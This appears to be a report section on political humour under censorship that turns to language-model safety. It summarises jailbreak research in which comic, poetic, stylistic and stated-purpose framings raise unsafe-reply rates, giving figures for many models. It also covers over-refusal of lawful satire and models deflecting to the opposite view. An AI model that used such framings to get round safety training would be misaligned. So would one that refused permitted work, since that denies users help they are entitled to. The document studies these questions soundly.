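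Cases from 2025 follow the same pattern. Turkish police detained the cartoonist Doğan Pehlevan and several colleagues at the magazine *LeMan* over a drawing in which two dead men, who introduce themselves as Muhammad and Musa (Moses), shake hands above a bombed city. The magazine said that they were ordinary people with common names. An Aesopian writer would have kept just such a harmless reading in reserve, but it did not prevent the arrests. In Russia, investigators jailed the comedian Artemy Ostanin before trial over a joke about a legless man on a skateboard, which nationalists took to be about a war veteran, and added a charge of offending religious believers. In Mumbai, the comedian Kunal Kamra sang a parody that called an unnamed politician a traitor. Supporters of the state's deputy chief minister recognised him as the target and wrecked the venue. The police opened a case against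 Kamra, but judges protected him from arrest.

### What Chinese censors remove

Governments also let some criticism stand while they suppress other speech, and the best measurements of how they choose come from China. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tests two theories of what censors remove. One is that they remove criticism of the state. The other is that they remove speech with collective-action potential, meaning speech that might help people organise, as a protest flyer is much more likely to do than a limerick, whatever it says about the government.

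Chinese censors read posts by hand and usually deleted them within a day, so the researchers built software that copied posts first and later checked which had disappeared. They covered 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011 and chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. This gave them 3,674,698 posts, of which they analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors had removed about 13% of posts overall. How sensitive a topic sounded was a poor guide to how often posts about it were removed, with rates of 24% for topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive and 16% for those they had rated low.

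What mattered was the event people were discussing. Online talk about a topic tends to come in bursts, and the researchers found 87 of these and traced each to something in the news. They then calculated

censorship magnitude = % of posts censored during the burst − % censored at other times.

If censors normally delete 5% of posts on a topic but delete 45% during a burst, the censorship magnitude is 40 percentage points. The magnitude averaged 27 points for events with collective-action potential, such as protests in Inner Mongolia, and was slightly below zero for government policies and other news. Some of the censored events had nothing to do with opposing the state. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, censors deleted posts about a rush to buy iodised salt, which was rumoured to protect people from radiation.

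King and colleagues also compared critical posts with supportive ones. Censors removed about 80% of both kinds during three collective-action events, and about 10% of both on three policy topics, including the one-child policy. They left up a blogger's post that called the government of Yulin shameless and immoral, but deleted another blogger's post that praised official policy on housing demolition and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou. The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which censors removed at a high rate all the time.

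Many sites hold suspicious posts for review before anyone can see them, so studies that only observe visible posts miss this censorship. To address this, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, each written by hand, in three rounds between April and July 2013. They randomly varied whether an account supported or criticised the government and which events it discussed. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event, but criticising the government made no consistent difference.

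The experiment also showed that the automatic filters were crude. Two thirds of the sites used them, and they held 40% of all submissions. Of the held posts, 63% never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions disappeared at this stage. Yet the filters were slightly more likely to hold posts that favoured the government, because they matched keywords regardless of what the writer meant. Wordplay may get past a keyword list, as when Chinese users write "river crab" for the government slogan "harmonious society", which sounds almost the same in Chinese. But King and colleagues conclude that clever phrasing does not get past human censors.

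Neither study compared jokes with serious posts, so neither can show that Chinese censors tolerate a joke because it is funny. The simplest interpretation is that censors leave most political jokes alone for the same reason they leave most complaints alone, and that they would delete a joke about a protest in progress.

Other scholars doubt that criticism is as free as this suggests. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the finding with work by Tai, who argues that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) reopened the question in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* by looking at official consultations, in which the government asks the public to comment on a policy. Criticism may be more likely to survive censorship when officials have asked for it.

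In May 2023 the Chinese authorities punished a joke that nobody could have used to organise a protest. The comedian Li Haoshi told a Beijing audience that watching his two adopted stray dogs chase a squirrel had reminded him of a phrase, then quoted a slogan Xi Jinping had set for the army, about a fine style of work and the ability to win battles. The authorities fined his company 13.35 million yuan and confiscated about 1.3 million more, a total of about $2 million. They also stopped its shows in the capital, and the police opened an investigation of Li. Soviet workers had made the same kind of joke in the 1930s. One man, given bad tinned cod in his canteen, quoted Stalin's claim that life had become better and merrier.

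The case doesn't refute the two studies, which measured deleted posts a decade earlier and left out arrests and other punishments. It shows that a government can ignore thousands of insults to officials and still make an example of one man whose joke involves the army. Nationalists' anger online may have mattered as much as the joke, since King and colleagues count nationalist outrage among the things that have collective-action potential.

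### What the jokes achieved

George Orwell wrote in 1945 that "every joke is a tiny revolution", a line often quoted in books about political humour. His essay was about English comic writing, and he meant that a joke upsets the established order without being frightening. Scott made a larger claim for hidden speech, arguing that private mockery keeps alive a shared contempt that people can act on once the danger recedes.

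Jokes alone can easily make resistance seem stronger than it was. During the Second World War, the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik took the many Czech jokes about the German occupation as proof of a vigorous resistance movement. Davies cites later research by the historian Chad Bryant that found the movement was negligible. Czechs had reported the jokes to their exiled government in London as a sign of resistance partly because there was little else to report. After the war, people across Europe remembered telling such jokes and concluded that they had been resisters too. *Humour in Nazi Germany* (2007) argues that humour was marginal under the Nazis, both as resistance and as propaganda.

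The defenders of the Feast of Fools held the opposite view, that mockery relieves pressure and so helps the people in charge. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen examined a modern version in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), her book about Syria under Hafez al-Assad. The regime required people to act as if they revered Assad, but it allowed some critical television comedies and cartoons, a practice Syrians called *tanfis*, or letting out air. Wedeen accepted that the comedies could relieve frustration, but she thought they also showed viewers how many others didn't believe the official praise, which is dangerous for a dictator. Her account is only partly a safety-valve theory, though others sometimes cite it as one.

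Waterlow reaches a similar conclusion about jokes that officials had not permitted. The man with the tinned cod was complaining that the system did not work as promised, not asking for a different one. Other jokes passed on practical advice, such as the altered slogan "He who does not steal, shall not eat". Waterlow argues that jokes like these helped people feel that they were not fools, and then they went back to work. He calls the result "ambivalent acquiescence". On his account, a joke could help reconcile someone to the regime even though telling it could lead to a ten-year sentence.

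Davies thinks that both sides exaggerate. He calls jokes "a thermometer not a thermostat", because they register discontent but have no significant effect on it. He notes that nobody has demonstrated an effect on a whole society in either direction. That is a fair criticism of the confident claims, but it is weaker support for his own, since small effects on a whole society would be very hard to detect. He accepts that humour helps hold small groups together, and protests often begin in small groups.

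Davies also believes that the jokes accurately reflected political conditions. In a paper for a 1985 conference on the fall of the Soviet empire, when most specialists thought the system stable, he treated them as a sign that it might not last. He was right about the outcome. But the jokes had flourished for some thirty years by the time communism fell, so they were little help in predicting when it would happen. Davies himself also notes that Franco's Spain had far fewer kinds of political joke, yet that regime did not long survive Franco's death in 1975.

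Once open revolt begins, jokes tend to become part of it. Davies gives the examples of Norway late in the German occupation and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and compares the jokes to decoration on the scabbard rather than the sword. In Bangladesh in 2024, the protesters who eventually forced out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina shared cartoons of her on Facebook, including one in which she paints a pie chart of the government's unpopular job quotas. They also ironically called themselves "Razakar", a word for collaborators. Abir, Chowdhury and Rahman (2025), in *Monsoon Uprising in Bangladesh*, argue that such jokes built solidarity. They studied posts from the uprising, many chosen for the attention they had drawn, so their study can describe how protesters used satire but can't show how many would have stayed at home without it.

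The folklorist Elliott Oring reviewed these explanations in *Risky Business* (2004). He thought political jokes under repressive regimes differed from other jokes more in the circumstances of their telling than in their wording. The same joke about a stupid leader can pass between two frightened friends in Bucharest and appear in a paperback in New York. If Oring is right, close reading cannot show whether a joke was resistance, relief or neither, and the large printed collections are poor evidence for any of these views.

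Better evidence would come from following two groups of people who began equally unhappy with a government, one of which heard many political jokes and the other few. If jokes work as resistance, the first group should be more likely to join a later protest. If jokes relieve frustration, it should be less likely to, and if Davies is right, there should be no difference. Such groups are hard to find because unhappy people seek out jokes. Dated police reports might help, for example if officers in one district arrested joke-tellers during a crackdown and officers in a similar district did not.

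An experiment could deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to hear a complaint as a joke, hear the same complaint stated seriously, or hear neither. The researcher would then ask what they thought their neighbours believed, which bears on Wedeen's argument, and whether they would sign a petition. But volunteers would have little to fear, and fear is a large part of what made the Soviet jokes worth telling. Secret government files could help with a narrower question, whether officials believed in the safety valve. An order to leave a comedian alone because he calms people down would prove that they did, though they could have been wrong.

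## The view that comic framing exposes a gap in safety training

Security researchers think joking sometimes works on a language model because, although the model understands the joking request, it was never trained to refuse requests of that kind. A censor who lets a joke pass, by contrast, may have understood it and decided that it did not matter.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) examines why users so often got early chatbots to break their developers' rules. One explanation it gives is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training did not cover. A model first learns from writing that includes verse, slang, many languages and a great many jokes, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. Suppose those examples include thousands of blunt requests for help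 with fraud but none phrased as banter. The model can follow a request phrased as banter because it was trained on so much of it, but it has not been trained to refuse one, so it may do what the user asks.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example was a standard computer encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits. Large models had learned it from their training text and could answer encoded questions, including some they refused in plain English. People almost never write to a chatbot that way, so the safety examples probably contained nothing like it.

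Their other answer is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a request that the model can't refuse without breaking an innocent-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The model then has to fail at one of its aims, and sometimes that aim is avoiding harm. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts stated purposes such as education and research as an example of this, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful.

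Joking may get past refusals because the safety training examples contain few jokes, or because a refusal is a poor reply to a joke. In the first case, adding joking examples should help. In the second, playfulness conflicts with caution, so the developer also has to decide how much playfulness to give up.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on more than 96% of the requests they tried, including all 32 taken from the companies' own safety testing. They argued that bigger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between aims comes from training, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model can handle more kinds of text that safety training might have missed.

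Both of those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the theory. Its main weakness is that it is easy to apply after the fact. Whenever an unusual request works, someone can say the safety training didn't cover it, and developers rarely publish the examples needed to check this.

### The humour experiment

Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, applied the theory to jokes. The experiment tested four publicly downloadable models on 920 harmful requests from three existing sets. Each model received every request first without any framing and then inside four versions of a comic framing. A model then classified each reply as safe or unsafe, and these classifications gave the attack success rate.

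In this experiment, the user jokes while making a serious request, rather than asking for a limerick or a sketch. The models still tended to reply humorously. The tone alone does not establish whether these replies contain as much substance as serious ones.

The comic framing had a higher success rate than the direct request in 42 of 48 comparisons, which covered four models, three sets of requests and four framings. The table gives the results for AdvBench, the largest set, with 520 requests. Each range runs from the least to the most successful of the four framings.

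| Model | Direct request | Comic framing | Framing with the humour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19% | 18.65–56.54% | 0.00–3.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.50% | 11.35–31.73% | 0.58–1.35% |
| Mixtral | 21.73% | 16.54–41.54% | 1.35–3.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.69% | 1.92–5.96% | 1.54–4.42% |

Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe replies to only one of the 520 direct requests, but to 294 when the requests used the most successful comic framing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number rose only from 14 to 31. All six comparisons in which comic framing did not increase unsafe replies involved either Llama 3.3 70B or Mixtral, and four of the six used the same framing. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that Mixtral may have had no safety training, which would explain its high rate of unsafe replies to direct requests. If so, Mixtral is a poor test of the theory that comic framing exposes a gap in safety training.

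The design's best feature is that it kept the wording of the harmful request identical in every version, so the framing can't have worked by hiding suspicious words. Something about the surrounding text made Gemma and the smaller Llama model much more likely to answer a request they normally refused.

More humour generally made the attack less successful. Cisneros-Velarde tried a longer joking exchange, which beat the original framing in only 4 of 84 comparisons. A single message with an extra joke beat it in 9 of 84. The proposed explanation is that too much humour distracts the model from the request. That may be right, but a theory in which both too little and too much humour reduce success can fit almost any result unless someone specifies the right amount in advance.

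### Whether humour was the cause

Cisneros-Velarde's main evidence that humour mattered is the comparison in the last column of the table. Removing the humour raised the success rate in only 2 of 48 cases and usually lowered it, with a very large drop on Gemma.

However, the version without humour is not a clean control, which should have scored about the same as the direct request. On Mixtral, the version without humour scored at most 3.08%, against 21.73% for the direct request, so the text left after the cut must have made the model less likely to give an unsafe reply. The gap between the last two columns therefore exaggerates what humour added. The cut also removed some wording that was not funny but may have had its own effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best version without humour produced about half the small rise that the best comic version did.

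Another problem is that Cisneros-Velarde used Llama 3.3 70B both as one of the four models under test and as the judge of which replies were unsafe. Comic framing succeeded least often against this model. It may have been the most resistant, since it was also the largest Llama model in the experiment, but a model might also rate as safe the kinds of replies it would produce itself.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are scored. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models and scored the replies in three ways. One attack translated requests into languages with little training text. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies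 counted as successes by the first method only translated the request back into English.

A second attack from the same study is closer to joking because it sets the request in a science-fiction story. One judge counted no successes in 150 cases, while another counted 56. Comic replies also mix substance with joking, so a second judge might have scored Cisneros-Velarde's results quite differently. Still, a rise from 1 to 294 is hard to attribute to the judge alone, because it would have had to misread hundreds of comic replies as harmful while reading the serious ones correctly.

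Repeated attempts can also make joking look better than it is. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, if each attempt has the same independent probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If a request has a 5% chance of working each time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. A user who asks plainly once, gets a refusal and then tries ten jokes may conclude that joking works even if it makes no difference. Cisneros-Velarde mostly avoids this error by reporting each framing separately. But 56.54% is the highest of four results on the same model and set, and the lowest was 18.65%.

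Finally, very few of the requests concerned politics or religion. *JailbreakBench* (2024) supplied 100 of them, ten in each of ten categories of misuse. The categories closest to politics are disinformation and government decision-making. Another 300 came from a set introduced in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) and based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, such as illegal activity. Developers want their models to refuse such requests, but they don't always want them to refuse satire. So a model that gives advice on fraud when the user jokes might still refuse to write a limerick about a prophet.

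### Poems and other styles

If mismatched generalisation is the right explanation, any style that safety training neglected should get past refusals, not only humour. There is much more evidence about poetry than about jokes.

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems that each contained a harmful request and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

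Those poems may be unusually good at getting past refusals because a single team wrote them for that purpose. To check this, Bisconti and colleagues also had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. The success rate was 8% for the prose originals and 43% for the poems. The models again differed greatly. The rate rose from 9% to 77% for DeepSeek's chat model v3.1 but fell from 2.3% to 0.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

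These poems don't need to be funny, so humour can't explain the result. But they differ from their prose originals in more than style, because a poet has to replace much of the harmful request's wording with imagery, whereas Cisneros-Velarde left the request intact. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate which feature of poetry was responsible.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, examined this in one model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers added or removed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Changing a single device altered the outcome only about 16% of the time. Adding rhyme to prose, for example, turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe replies, but in all seven the need to rhyme had also changed the vocabulary. They conclude that no single device is responsible for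 the unsafe replies and that irregularities of style and wording combine to produce them.

They also looked at the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each part of the request as it writes. Using these patterns, they could tell poems from prose almost perfectly but were much worse at predicting whether the reply would be safe. The model evidently detects that the request is a poem, but its habit of refusing does not seem to carry over to poetry.

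Unusualness doesn't fully explain the effect either. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, none of them comic, and tested them on 16 models. On one set, the success rate was 13.8% for curious requests, 13.2% for fearful ones and 12.2% for kind ones, but only 2.8% for threatening ones and 2.3% for passive-aggressive ones. Threats are presumably no more common in safety training than fear or kindness, and may be less common. The more successful of these tones make the user seem harmless or in need of help. A joking tone may do the same, which would make humour one of several ways to sound friendly.

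Even ordinary wording can have an effect. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful requests that specified a format, such as a list, with the same requests cut down to their subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave unsafe replies more often when a format was specified. Part of the difference may be because a bare subject is hardly a request, and a model could reasonably respond with a general description.

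Their next experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. Afterwards the model was much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. This fits a modified version of mismatched generalisation, in which the risky styles are those that appear often in a model's harmless training requests and seldom in harmful ones. People often ask chatbots for jokes, usually for innocent reasons, so comic requests may well belong to this group.

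### Stated purposes

A framing can also change the reason for a request. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to respond to 80 claims with rhetorical tricks, such as attacking the person who made the claim. The claims ranged from the result of a football final to the abolition of the US Electoral College. Kanke varied the framing of the request, but none of the framings was comic.

The refusal rate, averaged over all models and framings, varied by only 11 percentage points across claims. Framing made a far larger difference for two of the models. GPT-5.5 refused 33% of direct requests, none of those that gave a teaching purpose and all of those that mentioned a political campaign. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 38%, 0.6% and 85%, respectively. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly ever refused, whatever the framing.

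The contrast between framing and subject matter is real but somewhat smaller than it looks from these figures. The 11-point range is an average across models, including two that almost never refuse, which shrinks the differences between claims. For Claude alone, refusals varied by 16 points between broad subject areas. The claims were also fairly tame, so the experiment can't show that framing matters more than subject for more dangerous requests, such as ones about weapons.

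Some of the drop in refusals was probably reasonable. When Kanke gave a teaching purpose, 89% to 99% of each model's replies openly named the trick. The user received a labelled example, which is more useful to a student than to a propagandist.

The effect of mentioning a campaign may also explain why a joke might succeed where a serious political request fails. Someone who wants a speech or a leaflet may well say that it is for a campaign, while someone who wants a joke has no reason to. If the model refuses the leaflet but writes the joke, the mention of the campaign may be the reason, and the model might also have written a serious text if the user hadn't mentioned the campaign.

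Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, provide a further test with 1,350 requests about research, most of which asked for something improper. The most covert of the improper requests resembled ordinary scientific work, such as tightening a method description in a way that leaves out an important fact. Eight models refused only about a third of these, but 85% of the most open ones.

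The models usually identified the problem when asked about it. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked in a separate conversation whether helping would be misconduct, the models answered yes for 91% of the most covert requests. In a smaller experiment with 32 requests, they changed an instruction to do something into a question about whether it was acceptable, and refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The comparison is a little unfair, since asking whether something is acceptable invites the answer no, while an instruction invites compliance.

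These results fit the idea that a model can have an ability and fail to apply it when deciding whether to refuse, but not the idea that only strange requests cause this failure. The same method would be useful for testing comic framing. If a model complies with a joking request that it can identify as harmful, the joke has not disguised the harm, and the fault must lie in how the model acts on what it can recognise.

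The evidence suggests that Cisneros-Velarde found a real effect, at least on two models, but that humour is probably one of many framings that can produce it. None of these studies compared joking with an equally unusual serious style on the same requests and models. A good experiment would make that comparison, add a friendly but ordinary style as a third condition, keep the messages about the same length, and use several judges. If joking still worked best, that would be good reason to think humour itself mattered.

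### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some newer models resist changes of style much better than others. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles and tested them on 31 models, most of them newer than those in the poetry study. On average, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The rewritten requests succeeded 9.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% with GPT-5.4, 73.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.4% with Gemma 4 31B, which is from the same family as the model that humour affected most.

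These figures probably overstate the effect of style. The rewritten requests also gave the model an extra task, such as interpreting a text, which could distract it from the harm, and the judges had instructions to mark doubtful replies as unsafe. Still, neither problem explains why one current model failed eight times as often as another on the same test.

A later study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), found much lower rates on three Anthropic models, but no steady improvement. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. A single attempt to reframe the request persuasively worked 3.00% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may reflect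 a better attacker.

Franco also tried fixed templates, which treat every request the same way, like Cisneros-Velarde's comic framings. They worked 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The templates were not comic, but these results make it unlikely that a fixed joke would often work on those two models. A joke written for a particular request might work better, since persuasion that varied with the request succeeded more often than any template.

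Developers can narrow the gap. Xiao and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples in the same style as the rest of the training material restored most of the lost refusals, as expected if mismatched generalisation causes the gap. Meguimtsop and Acuna got a similar improvement without retraining, by adding standing instructions that told the model either to assess each request before answering or to follow principles of research ethics. Refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87% with the first instruction and 86% with the second, while refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6% and 4%. The rise in wrongly refused requests is small for a research assistant, but it could be larger for satire, where a harmless request may look much more like a harmful one.

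## The view that satire is legitimate speech and the refusal is the fault

Advocates of free expression regard a limerick mocking a president as lawful speech of a kind that democracies take particular care to protect. They think a model should write it whatever tone the user takes, and that declining is over-refusal. They therefore object to judging satire by the standard of jailbreak studies, which begin with requests that a model ought to refuse and so count a full answer as a failure. When a model refuses a serious request for satire but fulfils a joking one, they consider the refusal the mistake.

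Even when a developer wants its model to refuse such a limerick, there is a case against refusing, and it usually rests on human rights law.

### The human rights argument

The Oversight Board relies on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined. The article protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. The Board had already applied the article to Meta's platforms, where it defended a poem attacking the Argentine government and a slogan calling for the downfall of Iran's supreme leader. Its work on language models applies the same approach to text that models write.

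Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits some restrictions on speech. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, applies the treaty's conditions to chatbots. A restriction must rest on a clear public rule, serve a listed aim, such as public order or the protection of reputations, and limit speech no more than that aim requires. If a model refused to write a limerick about a finance minister's love of yachts, the developer would have to point to a published rule that covers the limerick, name the harm the rule prevents, and explain why nothing milder than a refusal would prevent it. Most refusals of political satire would probably fail all three tests.

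One objection is that the treaty binds governments, and a company that declines to write a poem has not stopped anyone from writing it themselves. The Board replies that, under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect rights too, and should look for ways to honour them where national law conflicts with them. The principles are not legally binding, and The Future of Free Speech admits that nobody is sure how far they apply to chatbots, whose conversations are mostly private.

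The Board also replies that many companies build their products on the same few models, so a refusal trained into one model can reappear in a writing app or an office assistant whose users don't know where it came from. Suzor, a Board member, calls this "censorship-by-proxy" in *An Export We Don't Want*. He is concerned that people in free countries will run into the speech restrictions of repressive ones. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want leaflets for a legal protest against the Chinese government. Suzor says carelessness by developers could explain much of the pattern, without any deliberate censorship.

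This argument is strongest against refusals that follow repressive laws, and the Board found more refusals for governments that punish criticism. It is weaker against a model that refuses to mock any leader, because that model, though tiresome, would not be extending any particular country's censorship to users elsewhere.

American free-speech groups also defend chatbots' political output. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, from the civil liberties group FIRE, argues that a chatbot's output is the expression of the engineers who built it and the users who prompt it, so the First Amendment protects it from the government. FIRE was responding to a July 2025 letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026)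 likewise treats AI output as protected expression.

If these groups are right, the government can't punish a developer for a cruel limerick its model wrote. But it probably can't order the developer to produce one either, since choosing what to publish is also protected. So a refusal could be a fault that no law can correct. The Board mostly avoids this difficulty in its recommendations. It asks companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a law or official pressure has shaped a reply.

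### The comedians' complaint

Comedians had described chatbot moderation as censorship before the Board tested any models. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), by Mirowski, Love and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, some of them held at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023. The comedians wrote material with chatbots, filled in a questionnaire and discussed the experience. Many found the jokes bland, and one compared them to 1950s cruise ship acts.

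The comedians particularly objected to the moderation leaving some people out. One reported that a chatbot declined to write a comic monologue in the voice of an Asian woman but wrote one for a white man. The developer presumably wanted to prevent jokes at the expense of Asian women, but the refusal would also stop an Asian woman from getting help with her own act. Mirowski and colleagues concluded that developers need to distinguish harmful speech from offensive language that people use to resist or to "punch up", meaning to mock those with more power.

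The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the chatbots of 2023. It records how refusals felt to 20 volunteers who write jokes for a living, but it can't show how common refusals were. It also can't show whether the jokes were bland because of moderation or, more simply, because the models were not very good at comedy.

### Ranking the models

The Future of Free Speech tried to measure openness more systematically in its report *That Violates My Policies*. It scored eight models on 27 questions worth up to 66 points. The questions covered the developers' stated commitments, their rules, what they disclose about training, and how they treat users. Sixteen of the points came from a test of the models themselves.

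For this test, researchers sent each model the same 64 lawful but controversial requests between 26 August and 10 September 2025. In 24 of them, they asked for the arguments behind a position, for example that Taiwan is or is not a sovereign state. In the other 40, they asked for a Facebook post promoting a position. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

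| Model | Overall score | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 58.6% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 58.4% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 57.9% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 45.8% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 31.5% | 79% | 80% |
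| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 21.9% | 75% | 40% |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to what a user will experience, because three quarters of the points have nothing to do with the model's replies. Mistral's model answered 95% of the requests but came sixth. The order in the middle of the table also means little, because the researchers sent each request only once and Gemini would have tied with GPT-5 if it had accepted about five more.

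The last two columns show that six of the eight models supplied every argument, but five of those six refused some of the posts. The think tank suggests that developers are wary of anything resembling advocacy. If so, models might refuse satire less often than posts, because it is less obviously part of a campaign, or more often, because it is one-sided and rude. The study doesn't show which, since none of its requests was for satire.

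The test gives some support to the claim that many refusals are unnecessary. In February 2024, a smaller version found that Google's model answered 46% of requests and Anthropic's 36%. By 2025, the figures were 91% and 73%. The two versions used different sets of requests, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but developers evidently found that they could do without many of their earlier refusals.

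Counting refusals can also miss deflections. For a companion chapter in The Future of Free Speech's report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University turned news headlines into opinion questions. They asked models to answer yes and to answer no, and to write social media posts on each side. No model refused. But when asked for posts answering no, GPT and DeepSeek each wrote posts answering yes 22% of the time. The opposite error was less common, at 11% for GPT and 13% for DeepSeek.

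When a user asks for a post against a policy and gets one in favour of it, the model may be deflecting to avoid the requested view. Some of these reversals may instead be mistakes, either by the model or by GPT-4o, which judged the side each post took. The difference between requests for and against a policy is harder to explain as random error. A satirist could face the same problem if a model agrees to mock a minister and then writes a gentle tribute.

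### How the law treats satire

The best-known American case began in 1983, when the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock liquor advertisement about Jerry Falwell, a famous conservative preacher. The fake ad had Falwell recalling that he lost his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

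In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the damages Jerry Falwell had won for distress caused by a parody advertisement. It held that a public figure can't recover such damages unless the parody contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. Falwell's lawyers had argued that the advertisement was too outrageous to deserve protection. The Court replied that jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes and opinions. An AI developer that tells its graders to penalise "offensive" jokes faces much the same problem.

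Some complaints about chatbots are also stronger than Falwell's because they meet the requirement of a false statement of fact. Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, describes how Google withdrew consumer access to its Gemma model a day after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained about it at a hearing. Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her. Mchangama thinks politicians endanger free expression when they demand that companies shut models down. But readers could have believed Gemma's stories, which were not parodies.

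European law also protects satire, though it allows more exceptions. In 2008 a Frenchman, Hervé Eon, waved a placard at President Nicolas Sarkozy's motorcade. The placard repeated a vulgar dismissal Sarkozy had used on a man who refused to shake his hand. French courts gave Eon a suspended fine of €30 for insulting the president. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that even this small penalty violated his freedom of expression, because criminal punishment could deter others from satire on public questions.

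Both judgments protect speakers from the state, but neither gives anyone a right to a chatbot's help. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is more relevant. It requires people who use AI to make a deepfake (a realistic but artificial image, recording or video) to disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical, artistic or fictional work, they need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedian who makes a deepfake video of a politician could perhaps put the notice in the credits instead of over the picture.

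This clause doesn't apply to limericks, because it covers deepfakes, which are seen or heard. But it shows that European legislators regard AI satire as a normal, lawful use of the technology, provided the audience can recognise it.

### What the developers' rules say

Developers publish documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 and Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, as well as usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. This report uses the 2025 version of Google's usage rules. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, is the current policy for Grok, whose developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

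OpenAI is the most explicit about comedy, allowing roasts and satirical news. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to impersonate real people but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from that rule only. Another rule forbids using Claude to humiliate individuals and makes no exception for comedy, although much political satire aims to humiliate someone. Anthropic's constitution leaves satire to the model's judgement but describes refusing to engage with fiction as a typical sign of excessive caution.

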